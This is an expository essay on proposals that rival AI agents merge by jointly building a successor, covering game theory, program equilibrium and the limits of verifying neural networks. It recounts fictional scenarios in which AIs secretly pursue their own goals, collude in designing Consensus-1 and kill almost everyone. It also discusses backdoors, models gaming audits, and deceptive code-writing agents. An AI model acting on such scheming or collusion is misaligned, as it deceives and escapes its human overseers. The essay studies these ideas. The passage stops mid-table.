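# Mutual verification and jointly built successor agents as conditions for AI merging

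## The proposal that rival agents build one successor together

Two agents with different goals can fight, trade or avoid each other. Advanced AI agents might have another option, which writers on the subject call merging. The parties to a merger would build a successor agent together, give it a compromise goal based on their own goals, hand it all their resources and shut down.

A party gains from merging only if the successor will do more for it than its no-deal payoff, which is what it expects to get without a merger, such as the outcome of a war it may lose or of a long stand-off that drains its resources. A party that has shut down cannot retaliate or renegotiate if the successor turns out to serve the other side, so it has to find out what it wants to know beforehand, from a rival that has reasons to deceive it. Verification here means any procedure that gives a party justified confidence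 in a claim without having to trust the other party. No AI systems have merged in this sense so far. The idea comes from mailing lists, forum posts and scenario writing, and much of the work that bears on whether it could succeed comes from computer security and machine learning research done for other purposes.

### Goals as numbers, programs as text

Discussions of merging usually describe what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. For example, an action with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 8, so the agent prefers it to a certain 7.

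Two utility functions combine easily on paper. If A(x) and B(x) are the numbers that two parties assign to an outcome x, the simplest compromise goal is a weighted average:

U(x) = w · A(x) + (1 − w) · B(x)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much party A's wishes count. Suppose A cares only about the number of telescopes in the world and B only about the number of gardens. A mountain has room for 20 telescopes or 2 gardens, a valley has room for 20 gardens or 2 telescopes, and each party owns half of both. If each builds on its own land, A gets 11 telescopes and B gets 11 gardens. A successor that weighted both parties equally would fill the mountain with telescopes and the valley with gardens, giving A 20 telescopes and B 20 gardens. The parties could reach the same result by swapping land, so the case for merging depends on how difficult it is to arrange and maintain the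 swap.

The early proposals also assumed that an AI is an ordinary program, with source code that sets out step by step what the machine should do and that another programmer can read. If a bank's software refuses withdrawals above the balance, some line in its source code states that rule. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did much to develop the idea of merging, described AIs this way in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His AI consists of source code that contains a utility function and a list of the possible worlds it cares about, and for each input it returns the output with the highest expected utility. A rival that had this source code could find the AI's goal by reading it.

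### Trade or merge

Dai (2008) put the proposal forward in *trade or merge?*, posted that July to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. The post starts from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Becoming one company removes some of these costs but adds what economists call agency costs, because a larger company has to keep its managers and staff working for the owners rather than for themselves. The company pays agency costs for as long as it exists.

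Dai thought AIs would face the same choice between trading and merging, but that merging would work better for them. The parties to an AI merger write the successor's utility function themselves, so unlike a human manager, it has no private interests to police. Every trade takes further resources, whereas a merger needs checking only once, while the parties build the new AI, because no counterparty remains afterwards. Dai added that this check seemed much easier than finding out what source code an existing AI runs.

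The proposal depends heavily on a jointly built successor being easier to verify than an existing AI, and there are some reasons to think it would be. An existing AI can send its rival a file and claim to run it, but the file can't prove that the machine does so. A questioner on the discussion forum LessWrong raised this problem in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* and also asked how a system could prove what it will run in the future. Max H replied that this is an empirical question like any other, and suggested attaching a debugger or a waveform reader to the AI's processor to see what is in its memory. This is sensible if the machine's owner has no wish to deceive, but a hostile owner has had as long as it liked to prepare the machine, and the inspector doesn't know where to look. If the successor is built on a site that starts out empty, the inspector can watch each part arrive.

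From this, Dai suggested that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until a single agent remains. Minds that can modify themselves but cannot merge might do something similar by all adopting the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party confirming that each had done so. He noted that this second process could stall when two blocs remained, because no third party would be left to confirm the changes.

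Dai noted that the argument seems to assume that an intelligent agent maximizes something, a view he had argued against elsewhere. He replied that an agent may have goals of another kind, such as answering philosophical questions, but that once it has satisfied them, its work on the remaining goals can count as maximizing. This reply is weak, since an agent might never finish with the first kind. Within two months he found a further problem, which he described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). Two agents who are rational by the standards of decision theory may both refuse to merge into a successor that is rational by those standards, yet agree to merge into one that is not. The weighted average is thus the simplest compromise goal, but not always one that both sides would accept.

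### Rebuilding under observation

The 2008 argument left open how a party would check the new AI during construction. Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, addressed the related question of how one AI could prove its source code to another. Suppose A wants B to know that it runs source code S. A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, built from scratch while both A and B monitor the work and see that S is the code that goes into it. A then gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down. B now knows what its counterpart runs without having inspected A.

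In 2009 Dai noticed that Freeman's method becomes a merger if both parties agree on the program S, and B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine. He called the technique secure joint construction because it had no established name. One AI proposes a decision-making program for the new machine, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build the machine together, each monitoring the construction to make sure that the machine implements the program they chose. Finally, they transfer all their resources to it and switch themselves off.

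The technique is meant to enforce an agreement without a court or any other trusted outsider. It does not help the parties reach an agreement. Dai deliberately separated these two problems, and he conceded to a critic that he was assuming that the necessary technology exists. The discussion that followed was mostly game theory about what a party could gain by cheating at the moment of transfer. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he asked what follows for different kinds of AI if merging lets machines coordinate more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can.

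### What changes when nobody wrote the program

In all of these proposals, S is a text that both parties can read and judge. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their source code contains very little of what matters. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, and they determine what it does.

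Training sets these weights, rather than a person. They start out random, so the network's output is nonsense at first. The training program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the source code for the arithmetic and for the training program, but a competent engineer could read that code and learn almost nothing about the finished system's goals. No line of the code, and no identifiable place among the weights, plays the role of Dai's utility function.

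*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by a group of forecasters about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes how little developers can verify about the systems they train. Training on internet text produces a system that can imitate many kinds of authors, and further training on instructions gives it something like a personality and drives. Developers also write down how they want it to behave and train it on that document. They cannot tell by looking inside the system whether it has internalized the document or has only learned to look good when examined. They have to do something close to psychology and watch how it behaves in various settings.

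Observers at the joint construction of a successor could confirm that its weights are exactly those the parties agreed on and still not know what goal it will pursue. *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, describes two further problems, both in the context of ordinary safety audits. A developer can hide vulnerabilities in the weights or shape a model to do well on the auditor's tests and behave differently in use. An auditor also cannot normally confirm that the weights came from the stated data and code, because a second training run generally does not reproduce the first.

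Dai was probably right that it is easier to learn which program a machine contains when the machine is new. But watching it being built does not make the program's goals easier to learn when the program consists of neural network weights. Marcellino argued in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* on LessWrong that much of the writing on superintelligences that cooperate by reasoning about each other's source code overlooks the likelihood that this "source code" will be a neural network, for which such reasoning may be computationally intractable. A reply questioned whether that will still hold deep into an intelligence explosion, the hypothetical period in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. By then, superintelligences may understand their own weights or no longer use networks of the present kind. This question is unresolved, and much of the disagreement over whether merging is feasible depends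 on it.

### Two fictional mergers

*AI 2027* takes the optimistic side of that question, at least as far as the machines are concerned. In the story, published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops an AI named Agent-4. Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable, if very long, code. The result is Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's goals. The humans can read all of the code but cannot understand it. China's AI, DeepCent-2, also has goals its makers did not intend.

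The merger happens in the version of the ending in which neither country slows down. By 2029 both have built powerful arsenals, and they agree to stop. At the AIs' suggestion, each country will replace its AI with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both America and China to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, America replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China replaces the chips that run its own AI. The humans think the deal is a compromise between the two countries, but it is a compromise between the two AIs, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The monitors can confirm that the chips are replaced, but they cannot check the new AI's goals.

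In an appendix on coordination technology, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why they think this could work between machines. They write that nobody can design the successor today, but that it will be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences (giving them the goals their designers intend), because whoever can align an AI to a company's rules can align it to a treaty. They expect the replacement to be trickier, because each side has to make sure that the other really carries it out. But they argue that cheating soon becomes dangerous. A side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs treaty-abiding AIs, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden data centres are possible, but the new AIs would be bound to hunt them down.

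This argument has merit, but it leaves two gaps. The deterrent grows with the share of machines that the parties have replaced, so at 2% there is hardly any, and a party that means to cheat would do it early. The argument also depends on the new AIs abiding by the treaty. That rests on an assumed solution to alignment, which a party to a merger would need to verify.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a newer scenario from the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, is less confident on this point. Its author, who signs as Steven, imagines three AIs at the end of 2027. Agent-4 has escaped from OpenBrain, Deep-2 steers China from within, and Elara-3 works more or less faithfully for the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have enough weapons to do terrible damage but would probably lose a war. The three agree to divide the resources of space. Deep-2 gets half,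 Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. To enforce the agreement, they design their own Consensus-1. Its public job is to police an arms-control treaty on AI, while the division of space is kept secret from all but top American officials.

Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs want new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them will take nearly a year. In the meantime, the treaty relies on measures that inspectors can confirm by looking. Countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the total, and hope they have succeeded. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. The three AIs that designed it are fairly sure that its goals reflect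 their deal, but they are "not entirely confident" because alignment is difficult.

The rival agents also do not shut down. Agent-4 and Deep-2 wait for their share of space and Elara-3 goes on working for its country, so this Consensus-1 is closer to a jointly built enforcer than to a full successor. Earlier in the story, Deep-2, then called Deep-1, joins forces with Agent-4 in what Steven likens to a corporate merger. No new mind replaces the old ones there either. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work side by side, and the arrangement holds because neither can seize power alone. If agents can get most of the benefit of a merger from such an arrangement, they have less reason to risk a real one.

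Both scenarios are fiction by forecasters, and they are not evidence that a merger would work or that AIs would want one. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of theirs is guesswork. The appearance of Consensus-1 in both scenarios adds little support, because Steven writes in the AI Futures Project piece that he took the idea from *AI 2027*. He had first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and both ran into trouble. He also chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war. The scenarios do supply a sequence of concrete steps, and at each step one can ask how a party would know whether the others were keeping the deal.

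### What a party would have to check

Before it hands over its resources and shuts down, a careful party would want to establish:

1. that it can watch the joint construction closely enough, and that the doubt it has left is small enough in view of its no-deal payoff;
2. that the compromise goal is precise enough to build into a machine, and that the other party has told the truth about what it wants;
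3. that it can show its own code or weights to a rival without arming that rival in case the deal falls through;
4. that the successor's design will pursue the compromise goal, as far as mathematical proof can show this before the successor runs;
5. that, where proof gives out, inspection and testing of a trained network would bring a different goal to light;
6. that the other party has planted no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret input;
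7. that the successor's goal will not go wrong without any sabotage, whether because training instilled something that merely resembled the compromise goal or because the goal changes later;
8. that the machine which finally starts up runs the design that the parties checked, on chips that do what they appear to do;
9. that the other party has really shut down, and keeps no working copy of itself somewhere out of sight.

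## How joint construction works and how sure each party must be

In Dai's secure joint construction, the parties bargain over the design of a successor, build the successor in a place that both monitor, transfer their resources to it, and then shut down.

Bargaining carries the least risk, because nothing the parties say at this stage binds them. But it has to end in a complete specification, because observers at the building site could not check the machine against a phrase such as "a fair balance of both goals". The building step needs a site that both sides can watch from the first delivery of parts, and a way to rule out that the machine is displaying a decoy program while running another. Transfer means giving the successor control of land, factories, computers, weapons and money. The parties can hand over some assets in instalments, but others, such as a permit or a third party's promise,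 can only be transferred whole. Shutdown comes last, and it gives no protection if one side keeps a working copy of itself elsewhere.

In a later online discussion of these steps, one supporter claimed that the parties could arrange them so that any deviation would help the other side. A sceptic with some business experience replied that almost every deal had involved cheating, and that it took a new form each time. In 2009, Dai and his critics worried mainly about an easily foreseen form of cheating, in which one party holds back its resources after the other has handed over its own.

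### Who transfers first

In the earlier example, each party owns half of the mountain and half of the valley. Working alone, A gets 11 telescopes and B gets 11 gardens. A successor that receives all the land gives A 20 telescopes and B 20 gardens.

Suppose that A transfers its land and B does not. The successor puts 10 telescopes on A's half of the mountain and 10 gardens on A's half of the valley, and B plants another 11 gardens on the land it kept. B ends up with 21 gardens, one more than it would get by keeping its word. A has 10 telescopes, one fewer than if it had never made the deal. Each party does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 11 when they could have had 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which transferring the land is cooperating and holding back is defecting.

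Dai's answer was to write a fallback rule into the successor's program. If only A transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if only B transfers, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the compromise only if both transfer. In the example, a successor that received only A's land would build 11 telescopes on it, and B would have only its own 11 gardens, nine fewer than if it had also transferred its land. A would lose nothing by going first.

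Dai offered this rule in reply to a critic who had objected that someone must go first. The critic was thinking of two machines, each rebuilt under observation. Neither could safely commit to cooperating until it had confirmed that the other had been rebuilt, but one had to be rebuilt first. Dai replied that a merger involves only one new machine, and that the question is whether a party gains by withholding its resources once that machine exists. Under the fallback rule, it does not. The critic answered that the point all along had been that a party can safely transfer its resources only to something that will act much as the party itself would have. By then the two were close to agreement.

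To follow the rule, the successor has to tell a complete transfer from a partial one. The parties therefore need a reliable list of what each owns, since B may have land that A doesn't know about. The successor also has to know how A would have acted, so A must put much of itself into a program that B can read. A could avoid this by staying switched on until both transfers are complete, because the successor could then return A's resources instead of acting as A would have.

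Transferring in small instalments is another way to limit the loss, much as in disarmament, where each country scraps some warheads and waits for the other to do the same. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) reviews the game theory of such processes. Each side must be able to verify the other's latest step before taking its own, and the schedule must never give either side a reason to stop. Such a schedule does not always exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard in general. The prospects improve if the players can rule out strategies that involve chance, which AIs might do by committing to lines of code that exclude them. The critic of 2009 thought that instalments did not solve the underlying problem, because a party that can transfer one instalment without risk can transfer everything without risk, and a party that cannot will still lose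 something to treachery.

None of this protects a party against a corrupted successor, because the fallback rule is part of the successor's program and works only if the machine runs the program the parties agreed on. If B has tampered with the machine, the successor can fill both the mountain and the valley with gardens even when both sides transfer everything on time. B then gets 22 gardens, while A gets no telescopes and has already shut down. The rule removes the reward for cheating during the transfer, so a party that intends to cheat has to do it earlier, while the parties are designing and building the machine.

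### The merge game and the source-swapping game

Dai conjectured that AIs able to merge could enforce exactly the same agreements as AIs that know each other's source code. Two participants in the 2009 discussion tested this by modeling each ability as a game. Both models build on an ordinary game, such as the transfer dilemma, in which each player picks a move and the moves determine the payoffs.

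In the merge game, each player names a joint plan and a fallback move for itself. The joint plan lists a move for every player. If both players name the same plan, it takes effect. Otherwise, each plays its own fallback. Suppose both name the plan "both transfer" and choose "hold back" as their fallback. Each then gets 20. A player who names any other plan triggers the other's fallback and gets at most 11. Neither can gain by changing its choice alone, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

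In the source-swapping game, each player submits a program instead of a move. The program takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move, and it must always finish running.

The possible equilibrium outcomes of each game depend on the players' security levels. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the transfer dilemma it is 11, because a player that holds back gets 11 or 21, while a player that transfers may get only 10. No equilibrium of either game can give a player less than its security level, since the player could switch to the move that guarantees it. Conversely, any outcome that gives both players at least their security level can be an equilibrium. In the merge game, both players name that outcome as the plan, and each picks the fallback that holds the other down to its security level,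 even if this lowers its own payoff.

The participants first had to settle whether it matters who moves first. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who has to choose a side openly first will always lose. If it tosses its coin instead, it breaks even on average, whatever its opponent does. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, when players can randomize like this in a two-player game, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which its opponent can hold it.

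A harder problem concerned correlated plans, in which one random event settles both players' moves. Suppose that A and B both want a telescope site that only one of them can use, and the fair solution is to toss a coin for it. If each tosses its own coin to decide whether to claim the site, half the time both will claim it or neither will. They need a single toss that decides both moves. The merge game as first defined could not express this, because its plans listed a separate move for each player.

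The source-swapping game could decide fairly who gets the site. Each player puts a number, 0 or 1, in its program, and both programs add the two numbers. If the sum is odd, A gets the site, and if it is even, B does. A player who picks its number at random knows that both results are equally likely, whatever the other player picked. Dai pointed out that this works only if the players exchange programs simultaneously, because a player who sees the other's number first can choose its own to win. Otherwise they need a cryptographic method for producing a random number that neither can manipulate.

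The participants fixed the merge game more simply, by allowing its plans to be correlated. This is reasonable because the parties can program a joint machine to toss a coin. With that change, the merge game and the source-swapping game have the same possible outcomes for two players, which are those that give each player at least its security level on average. Dai added that the result still holds if each player can decide after the construction whether to transfer its resources, since the parties can program the fallbacks into the machine.

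In this model, merging lets two parties enforce only what they could already enforce by reading each other's code, so the case for merging has to be practical, such as that one new machine is easier to check than two old ones. The model also takes the hardest part for granted, because a plan happens automatically if both parties name it. And it doesn't determine which plan they should name. Any division of the mountain and the valley that leaves both better off than 11 will do, but if A and B name different ones, neither takes effect and each is left with 11. Dai accepted this, saying that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

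### Program equilibrium

Economists had studied the source-swapping game before Dai's discussion. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His simplest program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching alone because the other's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called such a set of programs a program equilibrium.

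Tennenholtz extended the idea to any finite game. All players submit the same program, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its part of the plan. If one player's text differs, the others play the strategy that holds that player to its threat point, which for two players is the same as its security level. He proved that this method can reach exactly those payoffs that are possible in the game and give every player at least its threat point. His result did not cover correlated plans, and he left mixtures of programs for further study. Kalai and colleagues later proved a general result for correlated play in a broader model of commitment, according to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*.

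Copy-checking, in which a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two will defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the same objection using the example of charitable funds run by different AIs, whose code will differ because the funds support different causes.

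*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that the logical system in which it searches proves only true statements. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they will cooperate. The theorem says that if a suitable logical system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of X, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Both FairBots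 find that proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Their proofs assume the programs have unlimited computing power, although similar results hold when the programs search only for proofs up to some length.

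Another method, which takes less computation, is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that always simulate each other would never finish, so Oesterheld proposed one that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The chain of simulations then eventually ends, and two such programs cooperate. But programs of this type cannot enforce every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, even with only two players, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

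Parties to a merger can tolerate the weakness of copy-checking because bargaining ends with a single text that both have approved, and they need to read and understand only that text. But two parties can approve an identical file without either knowing what it will do, so agreeing on a text helps only as far as they can predict its behaviour.

### Language models that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict what programs will do by reading their code. They removed the explanatory comments from 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when generic labels replaced the programs' names,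 and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a random string. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs and play against each other. A match lasted ten stages, and before each new stage an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, others to use deception where it helped, and others simply to maximize their payoff. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead a reader. Yet they did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to them. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and then relied mainly on earlier play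 in the match.

The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one could be stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximizers took over. These results are weak evidence about mergers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at reading code. But most of the programs were short, and none of the 239 in the prediction test was written to fool an inspector. The players also read each other's Python code, not the weights of the network that wrote it.

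Rivals will often see less than each other's full program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analysed this case by giving each program probabilities about which program it faces, instead of the opponent's code. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and players don't randomize over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without transparency. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness, because its owner can change how it behaves on every other input. So if either party to a merger can alter the successor unseen, agreeing on a plan does not give the other party a reason to transfer anything.

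Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with a fixed set of eight programs. A program cooperated only if the probability it assigned to opponents it was willing to cooperate with reached a threshold, which the researchers varied. At every threshold, more transparency generally produced more cooperation, except in narrow ranges at low transparency. With full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. The programs were simple and were not language models, so the numbers would not carry over to real AI systems. But a party considering a merger also needs to know how high its threshold should be.

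### The threshold for merging

A party that merges gets one payoff if the successor is sound, meaning that it really pursues the compromise goal, and another if it is not. Call the merged payoff m, the betrayed payoff b and the no-deal payoff d, and let p be the probability that the successor is sound. The expected utility of merging is p · m + (1 − p) · b, so the party should merge only if

p · m + (1 − p) · b > d

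Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by m − b gives the confidence it needs:

p > (d − b) / (m − b)

Suppose a party expects 40 without a deal, 50 from a sound merger and 0 from a betrayal. It should merge only if p, the probability that the merger is sound, exceeds 40/50, or 0.8. It would gain 10 if the merger went well and lose 40 if it went badly, so it needs odds better than four to one.

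This level of confidence is harder to reach than it looks, because a successor is sound only if several things are true at once. For example, the other party must have described its goals honestly, and the chips must do what they appear to do. Suppose five such conditions have to hold, and a party checks each separately and is 95% sure of it. If the five doubts are independent, the chance that all five conditions hold is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The expected utility of merging is then 38.7, which is less than 40, so the party should refuse. With four conditions, the chance would have been 0.81, just enough to merge. With ten, the party would have to be almost 98% sure of each.

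If all five checks rely on the same instrument, they may succeed or fail together, and the combined chance can be as high as 95%. Repeating a check on a single condition can also raise confidence in that condition, unless the repetitions share a blind spot. But a dishonest rival will target the weakest check, so a 95% figure from tests on honest machines may be far too high.

A party with doubts can ask for a larger share of the merger, because a higher m lowers the threshold. But the shares cannot add up to more than the merger is worth. Suppose that a sound merger is worth 100 in total, that the two parties can divide it as they like, and that each expects 40 without a deal. If both are 77% confident, each needs a share of almost 52, and no division of 100 can satisfy them. Their doubts therefore prevent a merger that, if sound, would yield a surplus of 20.

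The fallback rule lowers how sure A must be that the successor is sound. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will transfer its resources. Without the rule, A is betrayed if B holds back, so even with a sound successor, A has only a 90% chance of getting its payoff of 50, and it must be at least 89% sure that the successor is sound. With the rule, A gets its no-deal payoff of 40 if B holds back, and 82% is enough.

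Transferring resources in instalments does not change the confidence a party needs. If a party transfers a tenth of its resources, and all its payoffs shrink in proportion, it stands to gain 1 or lose 4 and still needs a confidence of 0.8. Instalments might expose a faulty successor early, but a well-made corrupt one would behave properly until it had received everything.

The threshold also depends on how bad betrayal and conflict are. If betrayal would be worse for a party than losing everything it has, with a payoff of −50, the party needs a confidence of 0.9. The requirement falls if war would be long and destructive. If such a war would reduce the no-deal payoff from 40 to 25, with m still 50 and b still 0, the party needs only 25/50, or 0.5, and the five checks that were inadequate before are more than enough. The party could then rationally merge into a successor that has almost an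 even chance of betraying it. Its rival may have less to lose from war and still need 0.8, and the merger goes ahead only if both are satisfied.

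## Specifying the compromise goal and finding out what the other party wants

The compromise goal must cover situations neither party has foreseen, because neither will be there to answer questions. For the telescope and garden agents, it must specify what counts as a telescope or a garden, whether the tenth telescope is worth as much as the first, how much weight each party gets, and what the successor should believe about the world when it starts. Apart from the weights, these are mostly facts about A and B, and each party has to learn the facts about its rival from the rival itself.

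Two parties can use the same word and mean different things by it. Andrew Critch, who studies machines that serve several owners, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2020). Two people argue about privacy from AI systems and trace their dispute to a prediction about whether people would end up distressed, but they stop without knowing whether they mean the same thing by distress. In Critch's experience, longer discussion of a lasting disagreement always uncovers some confusion of this kind. Parties to a merger would have to find these confusions before they shut down.

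### The weighted sum

The weighted average of two utility functions is simple, and it also has theoretical support. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that chooses by expected utility and whose members all do the same. He proved that if the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a geometric argument for a similar result. Each plan the successor could follow is a point on a chart, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The successor can also choose between two plans at random, with any odds, which gives it every point on the straight line between them, so the region of possible plans has no dents. The plans worth choosing lie on the region's upper right edge, where neither party can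 do better without the other doing worse. Economists call these plans Pareto optimal. Because the region has no dents, a straight line can touch any point on that edge without cutting into the region, and the line's slope gives the weights on A's and B's utilities for which that point is the best choice.

The theorem also holds approximately when a group's utility function slightly violates the members' shared preferences. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that such a function differs from a weighted sum of the members' utilities by at most half the size of the permitted violation.

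But weights alone do not always fully specify the compromise goal. Dai imagined one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same utility function for staples. A successor that weighted the two equally would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, even if the difference were tiny, so the party with the worse chance would refuse to merge. Suppose the successor could achieve the paperclip goal with a probability of 0.9 and the staple goal with a probability of 0.8. With a weight of about 0.47 on paperclips, the two goals tie, so tossing a coin to choose between them scores as well as pursuing either one. The coin toss would give the parties a 45% and a 40% chance of success, which both might accept. But a successor with these weights could also skip the coin toss and score just as well, so the parties have to write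 it into the program.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem takes for granted that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Two rival AIs with different sensors and histories probably would not. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a Pareto optimal successor must do in that case. It has to estimate how well an action serves A's goal using A's beliefs, and how well it serves B's goal using B's beliefs. It also has to change the weights as it observes the world:

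A's new weight = w · P_A(o) / (w · P_A(o) + (1 − w) · P_B(o))

Here w is A's starting weight, o is everything the successor has observed, and P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities that A and B gave to those observations in advance, taking the successor's actions as given. Suppose the weights start equal and the successor observes an event to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. A's new weight is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, and B's is 0.2. After a second event of the same kind, A's weight is about 0.94. If the parties always assign the same probabilities, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents the result.

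The weights on the two parties' goals shift because both parties want them to. In an example by Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet. Critch and Russell proved that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

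In his 2008 post on merging, Dai had earlier proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals, but he soon found a counterexample. Two AIs can each pay to try one combination on a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and the money it would pay at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, so it expects 2.7 from trying it. But their guesses differ, and a successor with averaged beliefs gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying either is then worth only 1.35, so the successor tries neither, and the AIs would rather not merge. A successor that followed Critch's rule could try both guesses and give the contents to whichever party was right.

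Economists have faced the same difficulty. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler note that several authors had found it impossible to extend Harsanyi's theorem to groups whose members have different beliefs. Gilboa and his coauthors obtained a version in which the group averages both beliefs and utilities, but only by adapting Harsanyi's condition about shared preferences.

Critch does not recommend his rule as the right way to share a machine. He told Filan he worried that people would adopt it because it looked good to each of them by their own beliefs, and then lose badly because some of those beliefs were wrong. A party to a merger cannot leave when it starts to lose, so it would want to be very sure of its beliefs before agreeing to the rule.

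An AI considering a merger would also want to be sure of its rival's goals and beliefs. Critch's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Suppose instead that Alice lies and reports that red and green are equally likely. The robot, starting with equal weights, gives a whole cake to one person only if that person's weight exceeds two thirds. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight rises only to 0.64 and they split it. Alice, who is actually 90% sure the cake is red, expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get from a simple split. He might demand a different starting weight, but he would be bargaining on false information. The parties therefore have to verify each other's goals and beliefs.

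### Why a party would misstate its goals

Multiplying all the numbers an agent assigns to its options by ten changes none of its choices, so a party could seem to care more by reporting larger numbers. A party can still exaggerate even if both parties are put on the same scale, with 0 for the worst option and 10 for the best.

Suppose the successor has to choose a plan for a plateau and gives both parties equal weight. A values each telescope at 1, but claims that telescopes are of little use unless there are ten together.

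| Plan | A's true value | A's claim | B's value | Total with A's true value | Total with A's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
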